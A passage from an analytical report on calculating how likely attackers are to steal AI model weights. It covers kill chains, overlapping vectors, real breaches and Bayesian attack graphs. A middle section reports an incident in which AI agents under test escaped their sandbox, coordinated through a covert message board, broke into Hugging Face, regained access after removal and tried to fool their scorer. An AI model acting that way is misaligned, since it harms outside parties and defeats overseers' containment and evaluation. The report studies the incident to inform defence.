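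Averages like these hide large differences between steps. The defences blocked about 90% of attempts to spread to other machines by one common technique, but only about 10% of attempts to explore a system and collect data. An attacker who can choose methods that are harder to detect may face much less risk than the average suggests. If each step had a 5% chance of being detected, all five would go undetected 77% of the time. But some steps have no stealthy alternative, and if defenders block one of these 90% of the time, the attacker has at most a 10% chance of completing the route.

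Detecting an intruder prevents a theft only if the defenders remove the intruder first. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. If discovery were equally likely every day, a 30-day operation would finish undetected 23% of the time with the 14-day median and 84% of the time with the 122-day median. The true chances are probably higher, because Mandiant can count only the intrusions that someone eventually found. The 14-day median may also be a poor guide to how quickly defenders notice a quiet thief, because it includes ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves when they demand payment.

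Some footholds on routers and similar devices survive reboots and standard clean-up even after defenders find them. If defenders detect 15% of steps but remove the attacker in time in only half of those cases, the operation gets through five steps 68% of the time, compared with 44% if every detection led to timely removal.

### Breaking the kill chain

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the American defence company Lockheed Martin, bases a strategy for defenders on the attacker's need to complete every step. Its *kill chain* has seven phases. The attacker researches the target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs a way back in, opens a channel for remote control, and finally acts on the goal, such as stealing data. Blocking any one phase stops the attack. If defenders had an independent 20% chance of blocking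 each phase, only 21% of attacks would get through.

Hutchins and colleagues also argue that persistence can work against the attacker, because intruders reuse tools to save money and defenders can learn to recognise those tools. In the paper's illustration, one group attacks three times in seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery and discover a zero-day exploit. In March, the group packages and delivers the same exploit in a new way, which gets past some of the defences. By June, the defenders have protections from the preparation of the file through to remote control.

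This learning makes a large difference over many attacks. If each of ten independent attacks had a 21% chance of success, at least one would succeed 90% of the time. If the defenders learned enough from each failure to halve the next attack's chance of success, that probability would fall to 36%. The calculation assumes that the defenders notice the failures and that the attackers don't learn as quickly, but Hutchins and colleagues themselves describe these groups as adjusting their operations after each attempt.

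Critics dispute the kill chain's assumption that an intrusion follows a single sequence of stages. Microsoft points out that attackers don't always follow every stage. According to Dark Reading, critics also say the kill chain is little help with insiders, because its first stages happen outside the company. An employee with access to the weights could skip most of the seven phases. In SecurityWeek, Tom Kellermann of the security company Carbon Black compares modern intruders to home invaders rather than burglars. Blocking one action doesn't remove them, so they can try another from the foothold they still have.

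The kill-chain argument is much stronger for a stage that many routes share. Anyone stealing weights over a network has to get a very large file out, and RAND's SL4 includes hardware limits on how fast data can leave. At 10 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte would take 100 days, which is far longer than Mandiant's overall median of 14 days but shorter than the 122 days for espionage. Some of RAND's experts called such limits incredibly useful, and others called them ineffective. A limit on network traffic also can't stop a thief who carries away a storage device.

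### Steps that get in each other's way

Separate ratings can overstate the risk when success at one step makes another step harder. Suppose the first step works half the time and sets off an alarm only when it works. The second step then has a 30% chance of success if the first succeeded and a 70% chance if it failed, which is 50% overall. Multiplying the two steps' overall chances gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 15%.

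Attackers can often reduce this conflict by leaving the noisy step until last, when an alarm matters least. A disturbance can even help them. RAND describes operations that disrupt an important service in the hope that staff hurrying to restore it will bypass some of their own defences. An analyst therefore needs to know the order of the steps and the defenders' likely response to judge whether a noisy step raises or lowers the estimate.

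A small team also can't try every vector. Suppose ten independent vectors each have a 30% chance of success if the attacker concentrates on it. Trying all ten would give a 97% chance of at least one success, but an attacker with time for only two would have a 51% chance. Money also limits what a team can try. RAND put the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC2 operation would spend its whole budget on one of the cheapest.

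These limits matter less for OC4 and OC5, which have hundreds of people and large budgets. Criminals can also divide the work. Kutscher reports that groups specialising in break-ins now take a median of 22 seconds to hand their access to a second group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The second group's tools are often already in place. A team too small to complete a route may therefore need to complete only the first part and find a partner.

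### One opening in several rows

Many of the 38 vectors overlap, so adding up their probabilities as if they were separate can count the same risk twice. RAND describes flaws in machine-learning software as an AI-specific subset of broader vectors, and an armed break-in as a variation on direct physical access. It also uses the Target intrusion as an example of both expanding illegitimate access and attacking through a supplier.

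The general formula for two vectors subtracts the overlap:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose an attacker has a 70% chance of finding a usable software flaw of any kind, and a 50% chance of finding one in the machine-learning software. The 70% already includes flaws in the machine-learning software, so the chance of finding at least one flaw is still 70%. Treating the two as independent gives 85%.

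Splitting a vector into narrower rows can also hide risk. If RAND had divided one vector into five non-overlapping and independent methods, each with a 15% chance of success, every row would get a 1, even though at least one method would succeed 56% of the time. The number of high or low scores in a column therefore depends partly on how finely someone divided the list.

### Better-defended targets

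The ratings assume a company at SL1, a level RAND considers insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. RAND notes in its later report on algorithmic insights that most frontier developers might already be implementing the measures in the lower levels. Many of the ratings are probably too high for a developer that is doing so.

RAND's higher levels also require more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 70% chance of getting through each layer and the layers really were independent, the chance of getting through all of them would be 49% at SL3, 24% at SL4 and 6% at SL5. Weaknesses shared between layers would raise these chances.

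Better security doesn't lower every rating equally. The scores for vectors that target a particular defence are already based on that defence being present, so installing it is no reason to lower them. As RAND notes, a forgotten copy of the weights can undo otherwise comprehensive security. The experts differed widely on how much the higher security levels help. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

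### Which way the error goes

Whether separate ratings overstate or understate the risk depends partly on how someone uses them. The table compares the true risk with the result of the method in the second column.

| Feature of the intrusion | How someone uses the ratings | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| One success makes the next step easier | Multiplies them along a route | Too low |
| Steps on one route share a common cause | Multiplies them along a route | Too low |
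| The attacker can replace a failed step | Multiplies them along one fixed route | Too low |
| The route has many uncertain steps | Reads each rating as the chance of theft | Too high |
| Vectors overlap, or routes share a foothold or common cause | Combines them as independent alternatives | Too high |
| The team can try only a few vectors | Combines all of them as alternatives | Too high |
| Defenders detect and remove intruders quickly | Leaves out detection across the route | Too high |
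| The target is better defended against every vector on the route | Uses the SL1 ratings unchanged | Too high |
| One step is noisy | Multiplies them along a route | Open: depends on the order and the response |
| Security is strong in some places and weak in others | Uses the SL1 ratings unchanged | Open: depends on whether a route avoids the strong places |
| Steps help one another, but each also risks detection | Multiplies them and leaves out detection | Open: depends on which effect is larger |

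## What do real intrusions and tests show about combined routes?

Investigators can often work out how the steps of an intrusion fitted together, but they seldom learn how many similar attempts failed. Their reports are good evidence that attackers combine weaknesses, and sometimes show how much one step depended on another. Calculating a success rate also requires counting failures, which is easier for testers who run the attacks themselves.

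### A stolen key and the flaw that widened its use

In May and June 2023, a hacking group broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a public-private panel that investigates major incidents for the American government, describes the intrusion in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) and links the group to the Chinese government.

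The group had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in to Microsoft's email, the company's systems issue a token, or digital pass, and sign it with such a key. Anyone who holds the key can forge tokens and open accounts without a password. This key belonged to Microsoft's consumer service, so it should have worked only on personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open organisations' accounts too. The key alone would have exposed only personal email and the flaw alone would have exposed nothing, but together they gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

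The flaw was one of several weaknesses that had to coincide.

| Weakness at Microsoft | What the board thinks would have happened without it |
|---|---|
| The company stopped replacing consumer keys by hand in 2021, and had neither automatic replacement nor an alert for old keys | The 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 |
| Its software accepted a consumer key for organisations' accounts | The group would not have reached the State Department or any other organisation this way |
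| It had no check for tokens that differed from those its own systems produce | Microsoft would probably have stopped or noticed the intrusion itself |

An analyst who rated the flaw separately could reasonably have given it a very low likelihood, because exploiting it requires a key that nobody outside Microsoft should have. Once the group had the key, it could exploit the flaw. The two Palo Alto Networks firewall flaws depended on each other in a similar way.

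The weaknesses in the table also had a common cause. The board blamed a corporate culture that gave too little priority to security investment and risk management, and thought any one of the failings might have been understandable by itself. If neglect makes each weakness more likely, multiplying the shares of companies that have each one understates how often a company has all three. Multiplying the success rates of attack steps across a mix of soft and hard targets causes the same kind of underestimate.

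Investigators who know that a disaster happened will usually find failings that seem to explain it, so a verdict about culture needs some comparison. The board made one by interviewing other large cloud providers, and found that they had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

The first half of the route is much less certain. When the board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. It had 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider who stole the key when Microsoft created it to an attacker who broke the encryption with a quantum computer. In Microsoft's leading theory, the group first broke into the device of an engineer whose employer Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer credentials for its own network, and in 2021 the group used that access to log in as the engineer. It may have found the key in a part of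 the network used for debugging software, where the key should never have been.

Microsoft announced in September 2023 that a snapshot of a crashed system had contained the key, but it has no evidence of this. It never found such a snapshot and took six months to correct the statement. Nor does it know when the group discovered that a consumer key would open organisations' accounts, though it suspects the group found this by trial and error. The order of events affects any estimate of the combined risk, because the theft made the flaw easier to find if the group stole the key before experimenting, while the key was more useful to steal if the group already knew about the flaw.

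Once an attacker had the key and could exploit the flaw, access to email was close to certain, but the case provides almost no basis for estimating the chance of obtaining the key.

Soon after Microsoft blocked the forged tokens by invalidating the key, it saw the group try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing. A risk estimate that covered only the forged tokens would have left out those attempts.

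### Separate success rates from many organisations

One intrusion can't show how often such weaknesses coincide. Each year CISA's testers look for weaknesses in organisations across several sectors and try known attack techniques against them. CISA (2022) analysed 112 of these assessments from fiscal year 2021 and described a sample attack path with 11 successive tactics, which are attacker goals such as getting in or collecting data. CISA (2024) published a similar analysis of 143 assessments from fiscal year 2023.

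CISA assembled the sample paths from weaknesses representative of all the organisations. The paths show that common weaknesses can combine into a complete route, but no single organisation necessarily had all of them.

CISA's *FY23 Risk and Vulnerability Assessments (RVA) Results* (2024) gives a success rate for each technique across 145 assessments. CISA measured these rates, whereas RAND's experts had to estimate theirs. But on their own, separate rates can leave a wide range for the chance that several techniques work in the same organisation. Success rates for pairs of techniques would narrow that range, as they did for the teams of AI agents that Bhardwaj and colleagues studied.

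CISA's phrase "success rate for that technique across 145 RVA assessments" could mean the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of all assessments in which the technique succeeded. Suppose testers could try a technique only after breaking in, got that far in 50 of the 145 assessments, and succeeded in 40. The success rate is 80% of the attempts but 28% of the assessments. Only the 80% figure is a conditional likelihood, which an analyst can multiply by the chance of breaking in.

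Even with that ambiguity, the assessments have an advantage over incident records because the testers know when a technique failed. But testers have permission and won't be prosecuted, so they are willing to try techniques that an attacker might avoid. The organisations they test may also have little in common with a frontier AI developer.

The yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, the American telecommunications company, covers many more organisations, but its cases are real incidents rather than tests. The latest edition includes 31,000 incidents, 22,000 of them confirmed breaches, across 145 countries, according to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (Sivesind, 2026). The incidents happened between November 2024 and October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

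Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches studied, up from 20% a year earlier. Flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. Verizon also notes that the data predate the latest frontier models.

These are shares of breaches, so they don't measure the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose attackers try to exploit flaws 10,000 times and succeed 310 times, and try stolen credentials 1,000 times and succeed 200 times. Flaws would account for more breaches, but an attempt with stolen credentials would be more than six times as likely to work. The rise from 20% to 31% could mean that attackers tried flaws more often, that those attempts succeeded more often, or that other ways in became less common.

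An entry vector is only the first step in an intrusion. Fruge (2026), in *The 2026 Verizon DBIR Stopped Asking How Attackers Get in*, written for the security vendor XM Cyber, describes a new part of the 2026 edition on the later steps. For the first time, Verizon used attack graphs of users, groups and permissions in real organisations to model where an intruder could go after getting in. The method resembles the privilege graphs that the LAAS group built for one system in the 1990s.

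A map of permissions can show which routes share an account and which single change would close many of them. An analyst could use it to decide which routes to estimate, but would need other evidence of how often attackers complete them. A map that includes only permissions may understate an intruder's reach, because it leaves out software flaws that could open additional routes. It may also overstate the danger, because it leaves out the defenders, who may remove the intruder long before every reachable account is lost.

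### Techniques that appear together

Researchers can also study combinations by looking for techniques that the same attackers use. The usual source is ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods that the American research organisation MITRE introduced in 2013. It lists hacking groups and malicious programs with the techniques each has used. *Attackers reveal their arsenal* (2024) explains that every such entry cites the published threat reports documenting that use.

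In 2020, Al-Shaer and colleagues searched these lists for techniques that tend to go together. They used hierarchical clustering, which groups similar techniques, then combines the groups into larger ones. The review *MITRE ATT&CK* (2023) reports that they chose this method because most standard clustering methods failed to find usable associations in such complex data. One difficulty was that techniques are related in several ways at once. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that several preconditions can reinforce one another, an effect that an analyst who considers only pairs would miss.

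Trying several methods and keeping the one that gives usable groups also makes it easier to find patterns that exist by chance. According to the review, checking the consistency and importance of the groups was one of the study's main challenges. A good check would be whether the groups predict the techniques used in attacks reported after the researchers formed the groups.

*Investigating co-occurrences of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2022) covers 115 groups and 484 malicious programs. Two techniques, running commands through a scripting tool and bringing in further tools from outside, appeared alongside relatively many others. Both are useful in almost any intrusion, so the result may reflect how common they are more than what they depend on.

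The *lift* of a pair separates the two explanations. It compares how often two techniques appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

lift = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B)).

Suppose 92 of the 115 groups use one technique, 46 use another, and 40 use both. If the two techniques were independent, we would expect about 37 groups to use both, so the lift is only 1.1. Now suppose 12 groups use a third technique, 10 use a fourth, and 8 use both. We would expect about one group to use both if these were independent, so the lift is nearly 8, and this rarer pair is much better evidence of a link.

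Even a high lift can come from uneven records. Suppose researchers have studied half the groups closely and documented each technique for 60% of them, but have documented each technique for only 10% of the other half. Even if the groups chose their techniques independently, any two techniques would appear together in 18.5% of the records, compared with the 12.25% that independence would predict. The lift of 1.5 would come from the difference in how closely researchers had studied the groups. The arithmetic is the same as for soft and hard targets.

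A group's entry can also combine years of operations, so two techniques on its list may come from different intrusions rather than the same route. The lists record which techniques a group used, not whether they succeeded. They may help to estimate the chance that a group using technique A also uses technique B, but the formula for a route requires the chance that B succeeds once A has succeeded. Co-occurrence is better suited to helping analysts choose which pairs of steps to examine for dependence, or helping defenders who have found one technique decide which to look for next.

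### From a test of single exploits to an intrusion

Tests of AI agents can record every step and every failure. A cyber range, a simulated network with a target at the end, lets testers measure whole routes. Testers should report how often an agent reaches the target as well as how many steps it completes. Suppose one agent always completes the first five of ten steps and then gets stuck, while another completes all ten half the time and none the other half. Both average five steps, but only the second ever reaches the target.

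Other tests score single exploits. In ExploitGym, an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden value as proof. While OpenAI was running this test in July 2026, its agents combined flaws in OpenAI's own systems with exposed credentials and further flaws at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do so.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how the agents worked together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. This was too much for them to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often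 unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that it removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could all install software from a shared package store, where they found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report describe the order of events.

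| Date in July 2026 | What the agents gained | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | A message board in the shared package store | Agents on separate tasks could pool their discoveries |
| 8–9 | Access to the internet through flaws in the same store | They could reach outside services |
| 10 | 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were exposed on the internet | They could upload datasets |
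| 11 | Internal credentials, and then the ability to run commands, through flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets | They could spread to other machines |
| 12 | Administrator-level access to several groups of machines | They could reach more private data and credentials |

The agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. They needed both the exposed credentials and the processing flaws. The credentials gave them ordinary users' access, and they could exploit the flaws only by giving Hugging Face a dataset to process. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that agents can form attack paths "that may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately".

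The package store was also a shared weakness in OpenAI's own defences, because the separation between agents and the block on internet access both failed through it. Multiplying the two protections' chances of failure would have underestimated the chance of both failing.

Hugging Face first reported, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), that the intrusion had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. OpenAI later added that its agents had downloaded four private code repositories. The agents did not steal model weights. One file they took was 731 megabytes, and a terabyte of weights would be nearly 1,400 times larger, so the incident is better evidence about gaining access than about getting weights out.

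### Agents that build on one another's work

Different agents completed different parts of the route. According to METR, one agent found and posted the exposed credentials, then found the first processing flaw the next day. Others reproduced the method and shared what it revealed. An agent then showed that a second flaw could be used to run commands but stopped there, and soon afterwards an agent used the same method to run one. Because the agents shared a message board, an agent could start from the latest success instead of repeating the whole route.

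A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A route has three steps, and each agent has a 10% chance of completing each one. In the first column of results, all attempts are independent. In the second, each step has a 50% chance of being impossible for every agent, and otherwise each agent has a 20% chance of completing it, so the average is still 10%.

| Attackers | Independent attempts | Shared limits |
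|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50 agents working separately | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 50 agents sharing every success | 98.5% | 12.5% |

Agents working separately reach the target only if one of them completes all three steps. If they share their successes, a different agent can complete each step. The second column is probably more accurate for copies of one model, which are likely to have many of the same limits. Ron and colleagues found that even coding agents from different systems often make the same mistakes. Sharing triples the chance of success in the second column, a far smaller gain than in the first.

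METR has some evidence for such an effect. Before and during the attack, the agents worked together on projects to cheat on the test, and METR thinks they reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In some experiments, an agent risked failing its own task to get information for the others, which would make little sense for an agent working by itself. METR cautions that it can't tell how hard the milestones were without further experiments, or how much of the coordination helped the agents rather than distracted them.

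The agents also got in one another's way. OpenAI quotes one complaining that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its commands. The 700 attackers were not equivalent to 700 independent attempts. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, using the same discoveries. If they all needed the package store to reach the internet, their combined chance of reaching it could be no higher than the chance of getting out through the store.

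Failure at the set task led agents to try other routes. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and METR found that some of the tasks were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. An analyst who looked only at the test scores would have seen a failed exploit and concluded that the agent posed little danger, although the failure made the agent more likely to attack something else.

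OpenAI's attempts to remove the agents also failed to erase what they had discovered. On 5 July, the company found that agents had gained administrator access to the package store. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the store, which also erased an earlier message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board and were back on the internet. OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first board existed, and it thinks that training reinforced their habit of using improvised channels.

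On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the store. They used them to regain administrator access there without having to repeat the earlier break-in, then took control of a group of OpenAI's own machines. Removing an intruder ends the routes from a foothold only if the defenders also remove or disable whatever the intruder left behind.

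OpenAI had noticed parts of this activity before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network. Staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI believes its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

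The agents ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do. In a later experiment, it found that the instructions and software surrounding its public products could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by a factor of more than 100. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less informative about an attacker who runs a model without those protections.

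### Failures that leave no record

People learn about most intrusions because an attacker succeeded and somebody noticed, so records of these intrusions can't show how hard it was to combine the steps. If an intrusion needs two steps, every recorded success will include both, whether 1% or 99% of attackers who complete the first step go on to complete the second. Calculating that percentage would also require knowing how many attackers stopped after the first step.

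The same selection can make independent alternative routes look dependent. Suppose attackers try two independent methods, each with a 50% chance of working, and need only one to work. In a quarter of operations both methods fail, and nobody hears about those operations. Among the successful operations, the second method worked every time the first failed, but only half the time when the first worked. A reader of the record could wrongly conclude that failure with one method makes success with the other more likely.

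Records also leave out intrusions that nobody discovers. The State Department noticed the 2023 email intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for extra logging and written its own alerts for unusual access to mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few, if any, of the other victims had bought the same logging, and most of them learned of the intrusion from Microsoft. If the State Department had chosen a cheaper licence without that logging, the theft might have gone on for much longer, and records of that period would have omitted this combined intrusion. The intrusion's start date is uncertain because the relevant logs went back only 30 days.

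It is hard to say whether this filter makes combined intrusions look more or less common than they are. If each step has a 15% chance of discovery, a one-step operation enters the record 15% of the time and a five-step operation 56% of the time, so long routes are overrepresented. But a skilled group might face only a 2% chance at each step, and defenders would then discover its five-step operations just 10% of the time. If the most skilled groups also combine the most steps, the record would contain too few of their operations.

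The Hugging Face intrusion is unusual because the attackers' own records survive, including many of their failures. Agents planted a substitute for a trusted piece of software in OpenAI's package store, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. Others tried to create Hugging Face accounts, apparently without success. An agent that had taken over one Hugging Face machine tried to read credentials across the wider system but was denied access. In their largest projects, the agents tried to find a general way to fool the test's scorer, but they never found one during the period METR studied. The effort did not improve their scores, because they were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained each flag, and OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check.

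Researchers could use those records to estimate how often individual steps failed and which successes the agents reused. They can't use them to estimate how often a similar group of agents would fail to break into a company at all, because METR and OpenAI chose these runs for study after a successful attack.

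## How can a combined likelihood be calculated?

To calculate a combined likelihood, an analyst needs a map of the attack steps, a conditional likelihood for each one, and a method that counts shared steps only once. An analyst can do this by hand for a few routes, but larger networks require software. Most available methods are versions of the same calculation.

### Four routes through one foothold

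Suppose an attacker can gain a foothold in a developer's network by deceiving an employee (a 30% chance of success) or by exploiting a flaw in the remote-login service (20%). From there, the attacker can reach the weights through a backup server or an engineer's account, each with a 30% chance of success. This gives four possible routes to the weights. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the attacker tries every available option and that the steps are independent unless stated otherwise.

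| Calculation | Chance of theft |
|---|---|
| Best single route | 9% |
| Four routes treated as independent | 26.8% |
| Shared steps counted once | 22.4% |
| The same, if failing at the first further step raises the second to 40% | 25.5% |
| The same, if defenders also evict the attacker between the two 20% of the time | 23.1% |

Rated separately, the routes have chances of 9%, 9%, 6% and 6%. Each would get a 1 on RAND's scale, although the attacker's overall chance belongs in the next band up. Combining the four as independent alternatives gives 26.8%, which is too high because it treats each route as having its own separate attempt at getting in. The correct calculation handles each stage once:

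P(foothold) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%

P(weights given foothold) = 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

P(weights) = 0.44 × 0.51 = 22.4%

Learning by the attacker changes only the second line. If an attacker who fails at the backup server learns enough to have a 40% chance with the engineer's account, the chance of reaching the weights from the foothold rises to 58% (1 − 0.7 × 0.6), and the total rises to 25.5%. If the defenders also evict 20% of attackers after that first failure, only 80% make the second attempt. The chance from the foothold is then 52.4% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4), and the total is 23.1%.

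Common causes can raise or lower the combined likelihood. If both further steps exploit the same flaw and always succeed or fail together, the second adds nothing and the total falls to 13.2% (0.44 × 0.3). Suppose instead that half of attackers are skilled, with chances of 45% and 30% at the two ways in and 50% at each further step, while the others have chances of 15% and 10% at the ways in and 10% at each further step. The average chances are the same as before, but the skilled attackers succeed 46% of the time and the others 4%, averaging 25.3%. Differences in skill make the alternatives within each stage more likely to succeed or fail together, which lowers the total, but they do the same for the two stages, which raises it by more.

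### Bayesian attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph does the same calculation for a whole network. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) describes how to build one. Each node is a state the attacker may reach, such as being able to run commands on a particular server. Arrows lead to each node from its parents, the states that make it possible. The analyst gives each node a conditional probability table, which lists its probability for every combination of reached and unreached parents.

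Suppose an attacker can reach a server from either of two machines. The exploit from the first machine works 30% of the time, and the one from the second works 20% of the time. Because either route is enough, the server is an OR node. If the attacker needed both machines and both exploits, it would be an AND node.

| Machines the attacker already holds | Server, if either is enough | Server, if both are needed |
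|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| First only | 30% | 0% |
| Second only | 20% | 0% |
| Both | 44% | 6% |

Multiplying the relevant entry from each table gives the probability of one complete outcome, in which the attacker has reached certain states and not others. Adding the probabilities of all outcomes in which the attacker reaches the weights gives the combined likelihood. Because each outcome either includes the foothold or doesn't, this calculation doesn't count the foothold twice when routes share it.

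Defenders can use the same graph to update these probabilities during an intrusion. If they discover the foothold in the four-route example, the chance of theft rises from 22.4% to 51%. They can also infer how the attacker got in. Given the foothold, there is a 68% chance that the deception worked (0.3 ÷ 0.44) and a 45% chance that the login flaw did. If the defenders then rule out the deception, the attacker must have used the login flaw.

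Muñoz-González and colleagues state several assumptions that exclude some of the dependences that make separate ratings misleading. They assume that exploiting a flaw on one machine doesn't change the chance of exploiting the same flaw on another, that attackers don't improve during the attack, and that all attackers have the same skills. The basic graph also leaves out social engineering, insiders and unknown flaws, which matter a great deal for the theft of weights. An analyst can add any of these as extra nodes or table entries, but must find the probabilities for them. Without such additions, a Bayesian attack graph accounts for shared steps and preconditions but not for learning or common causes.

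### What grows too fast

Listing every outcome is practical only for very small graphs. Each node doubles the number of outcomes, so a graph with 40 nodes would need 8,192 gigabytes of memory. The table for a single node can also become too large for an expert to estimate row by row. A node with ten parents has a table of 1,024 rows, although a computer can fill them in with the AND or OR rule.

Exact inference gets the same answer without listing every outcome. One method, variable elimination, sums over one node at a time and keeps only the intermediate tables it still needs. In a seven-node example from Muñoz-González and colleagues, the full list has 128 entries, but the largest intermediate table has 16, or eight if the analyst removes the nodes in a better order. Another method, the junction tree, groups nodes into overlapping clusters and passes partial results between them. It stores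 those results, so it can find the probabilities for every node without starting again for each one.

The junction tree took less than a second on average on random graphs of 130 nodes with at most two parents each, while variable elimination took almost 1,000 seconds. Part of this difference arose because the comparison favoured the junction tree, which used a good ordering while variable elimination used a random one, but variable elimination also has to repeat its work for every node. The junction tree could update up to 1,000 nodes with new evidence in less than a second on graphs made of small, loosely connected clusters. Cluster size mattered more than total network size, so exact answers are most practical for a company that keeps its systems well separated.

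For dense graphs with thousands of nodes, approximate inference is more realistic. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference*, use loopy belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange estimates until the values settle. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and its typical error in their tests was below three percentage points. They argue that this error is acceptable because the input probabilities are rough and teams mostly use the results to rank threats. That is reasonable for a likelihood of 22%, but much less reassuring if the developer needs to know whether the chance of theft is 1% or 4%.

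A third option is sampling, in which a computer simulates the attack many times, drawing each node's result from its table, and counts how often the attacker reaches the weights. In 10,000 runs of the four-route example, the estimate would usually be within about 0.8 percentage points of 22.4%. But if the true chance were 0.1%, 10,000 runs would produce only about ten thefts, too few for a reliable estimate. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) compares the speed and accuracy of three sampling methods, including how well they work when some nodes are known to be compromised.

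### Shared steps and hidden links

*Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of how large the error from shared steps can be. An attacker must succeed at one exploit before trying any of five others, and each of the six has a 50% chance of success. The correct chance of reaching the goal is 48%, but treating the five routes as independent gives 76%.

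The method finds the states where routes branch apart and considers each possibility separately. In the four-route example, if the attacker has the foothold, the further steps are independent and the chance of theft is 51%. Otherwise, the chance is zero. Weighting these results by the 44% chance of having the foothold and the 56% chance of not having it gives an overall chance of 22.4%. Each additional branching state can double the number of cases, so the method slows down when many routes branch and rejoin.

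The results can change which weakness a team fixes first. In Homer and colleagues' example of a small network, the attacker has a 47% chance of taking over a database server. Fixing the flaw on the public web server lowers that to 43%. Fixing the flaw on employees' workstations, or blocking connections from the workstations to the database, lowers it to 12%. A list of flaws with separate scores would not show that the workstations are the main route to the database.

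Homer and colleagues then tried the method on a university department's computers and found flaws whose chances of being exploited shared a common cause. One server had 67 flaws, 62 of them in the Firefox browser, and another had four flaws in two programs. The method put their chances of compromise at 99% and 89%. The administrator objected that many flaws in one program don't give an attacker many independent chances, because someone who lacks the skill to exploit that program will probably fail at all of them.

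The researchers added a node for whether the attacker can exploit each program. The estimates became 98% and 73%, which fitted the administrator's view that the first server was much more exposed. The researchers also recommend this correction when an attacker must exploit the same flaw on two machines. If the chance is 60% on each machine, the true chance of exploiting both is close to 60%, because an attacker who has exploited the flaw once will almost certainly manage it again. Multiplying the two chances would give only 36%. The extra node therefore lowers the estimate when the attacker has alternatives and raises it when the attacker needs several steps in sequence.

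Even after this correction, the administrator didn't treat the servers as urgent, because people rarely opened the vulnerable programs on them. The model had assumed an 80% chance that someone would. Correcting the dependence was useful, but it couldn't make up for that poor estimate.

### When a route leads back to itself

Intruders may be able to move between a web server and a workstation in either direction, depending on which they break into first. A graph of these possibilities contains a loop, which an ordinary Bayesian network doesn't allow, because each machine's probability of being compromised would depend partly on itself.

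Suppose an attacker can break into machine X directly 30% of the time and machine Y 20% of the time, and from either one has a 50% chance of reaching the other. The correct chance of reaching X is 37%, because the attacker can get there directly or through Y:

1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 37%.

If an analyst instead keeps applying the OR formula around the loop until the results stop changing, the chance of reaching X is calculated as 43%. The estimate for Y includes attackers who came from X, and the formula counts them again as if they were reaching X for the first time.

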